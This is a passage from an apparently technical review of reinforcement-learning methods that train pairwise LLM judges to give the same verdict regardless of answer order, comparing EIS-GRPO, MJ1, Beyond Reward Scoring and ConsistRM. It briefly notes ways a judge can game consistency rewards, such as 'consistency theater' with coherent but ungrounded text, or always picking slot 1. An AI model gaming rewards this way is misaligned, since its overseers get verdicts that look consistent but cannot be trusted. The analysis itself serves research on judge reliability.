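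The method also helped a judge trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. Its consistency on ReasoningJudgeBench rose from 57.8% to 73.6%, and its mean accuracy rose by about 3.5 points. How much the cross-order term contributed is unknown without an ordinary GRPO run from the same model for comparison.

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues use an example to explain why the cross-order term fails. In one order, 12 outputs get a reward of 1.5 and four get 1.0. In the other, 12 get 0 and four get 1.0. An output with a reward of 1.0 is among the worst in the first order and among the best in the second, but the cross-order term gives it the same advantage, about +0.28, in both. Training therefore only weakly reinforces the judge's rare good outputs in the order where it does badly. Adding the within-order term changes the advantage of these 1.0 outputs to −1.45 in the first order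 and +2.02 in the second.

The explanation is only partly convincing for verdicts scored 0 or 1. If the judge is right 12 times out of 16 in one order and 4 times out of 16 in the other, the cross-order term gives +1 to every correct verdict and −1 to every wrong one, so the signs are right. Correct verdicts in the weaker order get a smaller advantage than the +1.73 they would get within that order alone, but this does not obviously explain why the judge barely changed during training. The run may also have been unlucky.

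On ReasoningJudgeBench, consistency rose from 72.5% with 24 outputs per pair to 80.5% with 32, but did not improve further with 64. Xu and colleagues conclude that the method needs groups large enough to provide a strong contrast between orders. An 8-point increase from only four more samples per order could also mean that results vary considerably between training runs. If they do, the differences between the advantage terms are less certain too.

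### Variants that pay for agreement

Later projects add a separate reward for consistency to the accuracy reward. In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) trained a judge that compares responses containing images. It describes the images, lists the claims in each response, checks the claims against the descriptions, and then evaluates and scores the responses. During training, a program swaps the two responses in the input and in the judge's descriptions, claims and checks. The judge then rewrites only the evaluation and scores. It earns an extra reward of 1 if it still prefers the same response after the swap, whether or not that response is the labelled winner.

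Before Kumar and colleagues introduced this consistency reward, their judge picked the first response about twice as often as the second in each training batch, a slot gap of about 33 points, although the labels were balanced. Afterwards the two counts were nearly equal. This is the most direct report of a slot preference shrinking under a consistency reward, but it comes from training batches, and equal counts can hide opposite preferences on different kinds of pair. They do not report a flip rate or a run without the reward.

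Rewriting only the last part saves computation but limits what the check can detect. If the judge gives whichever image comes first a more generous description, the program moves that description along with the response. The preference then follows the response and earns the reward, even though position caused it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge a related risk they call "consistency theater", in which a judge passes the check with coherent text that does not depend on the images.

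*Beyond Reward Scoring* (Zou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) trains two models that discuss which of two responses a human preferred. Each judgment earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, plus a bonus of +1 if the model is right in both orders. On an unclear pair, the basic reward averages zero for any $q$ and the bonus averages $q(1-q)$, so in principle the bonus works against a slot preference just as the pair-level reward does. The main ablations vary other parts of the system, so they do not isolate the effect of the bonus.

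*ConsistRM* uses no human labels and rewards agreement between repeated verdicts in the same order, rather than across both orders. A verdict earns this reward by matching the judge's other samples and its verdicts from earlier training rounds. The paper reports less position bias after training, but a judge that always picked slot 1 would earn this part of the reward in full.

### Sparse rewards, extra samples and remaining flips

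The pair-level reward gives the judge less to learn from than the accuracy reward. With five samples per input, as Whitehouse and colleagues used, a judge that picks at random on unclear pairs gets no signal from 24% of groups under the pair-level reward, compared with 6% under the accuracy reward. For a judge that picks slot 1 in 95% of cases, about 78% of groups give no signal under either reward. The pair-level reward also adds noise, because a correct verdict gets no reward if its partner is wrong. The bonus that Zou and colleagues use avoids some of this, because the judge still gets the ordinary reward for each verdict.

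Sampling both orders takes twice as many outputs per pair unless the developer halves the number in each order. Xu and colleagues halved it, so EIS-GRPO took no longer than ordinary GRPO with 32 samples in a single order. Their best judge became worse at some chat evaluation, falling from 83.3% to 77.8% on a test of helpfulness and safety. They attribute this to training only on reasoning problems, and the both-order method may not have contributed.

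None of these methods made a pairwise judge's verdicts independent of answer order. Meta's 70B judge, trained with the accuracy reward alone, changed its verdict on about a fifth of pairs when the order was swapped. That is close to the rate that remained after EIS-GRPO, so a larger model may reduce flips as much as a special reward does. Xu and colleagues report only consistency, so their judge's remaining flips could reflect a slot preference, close calls or both.
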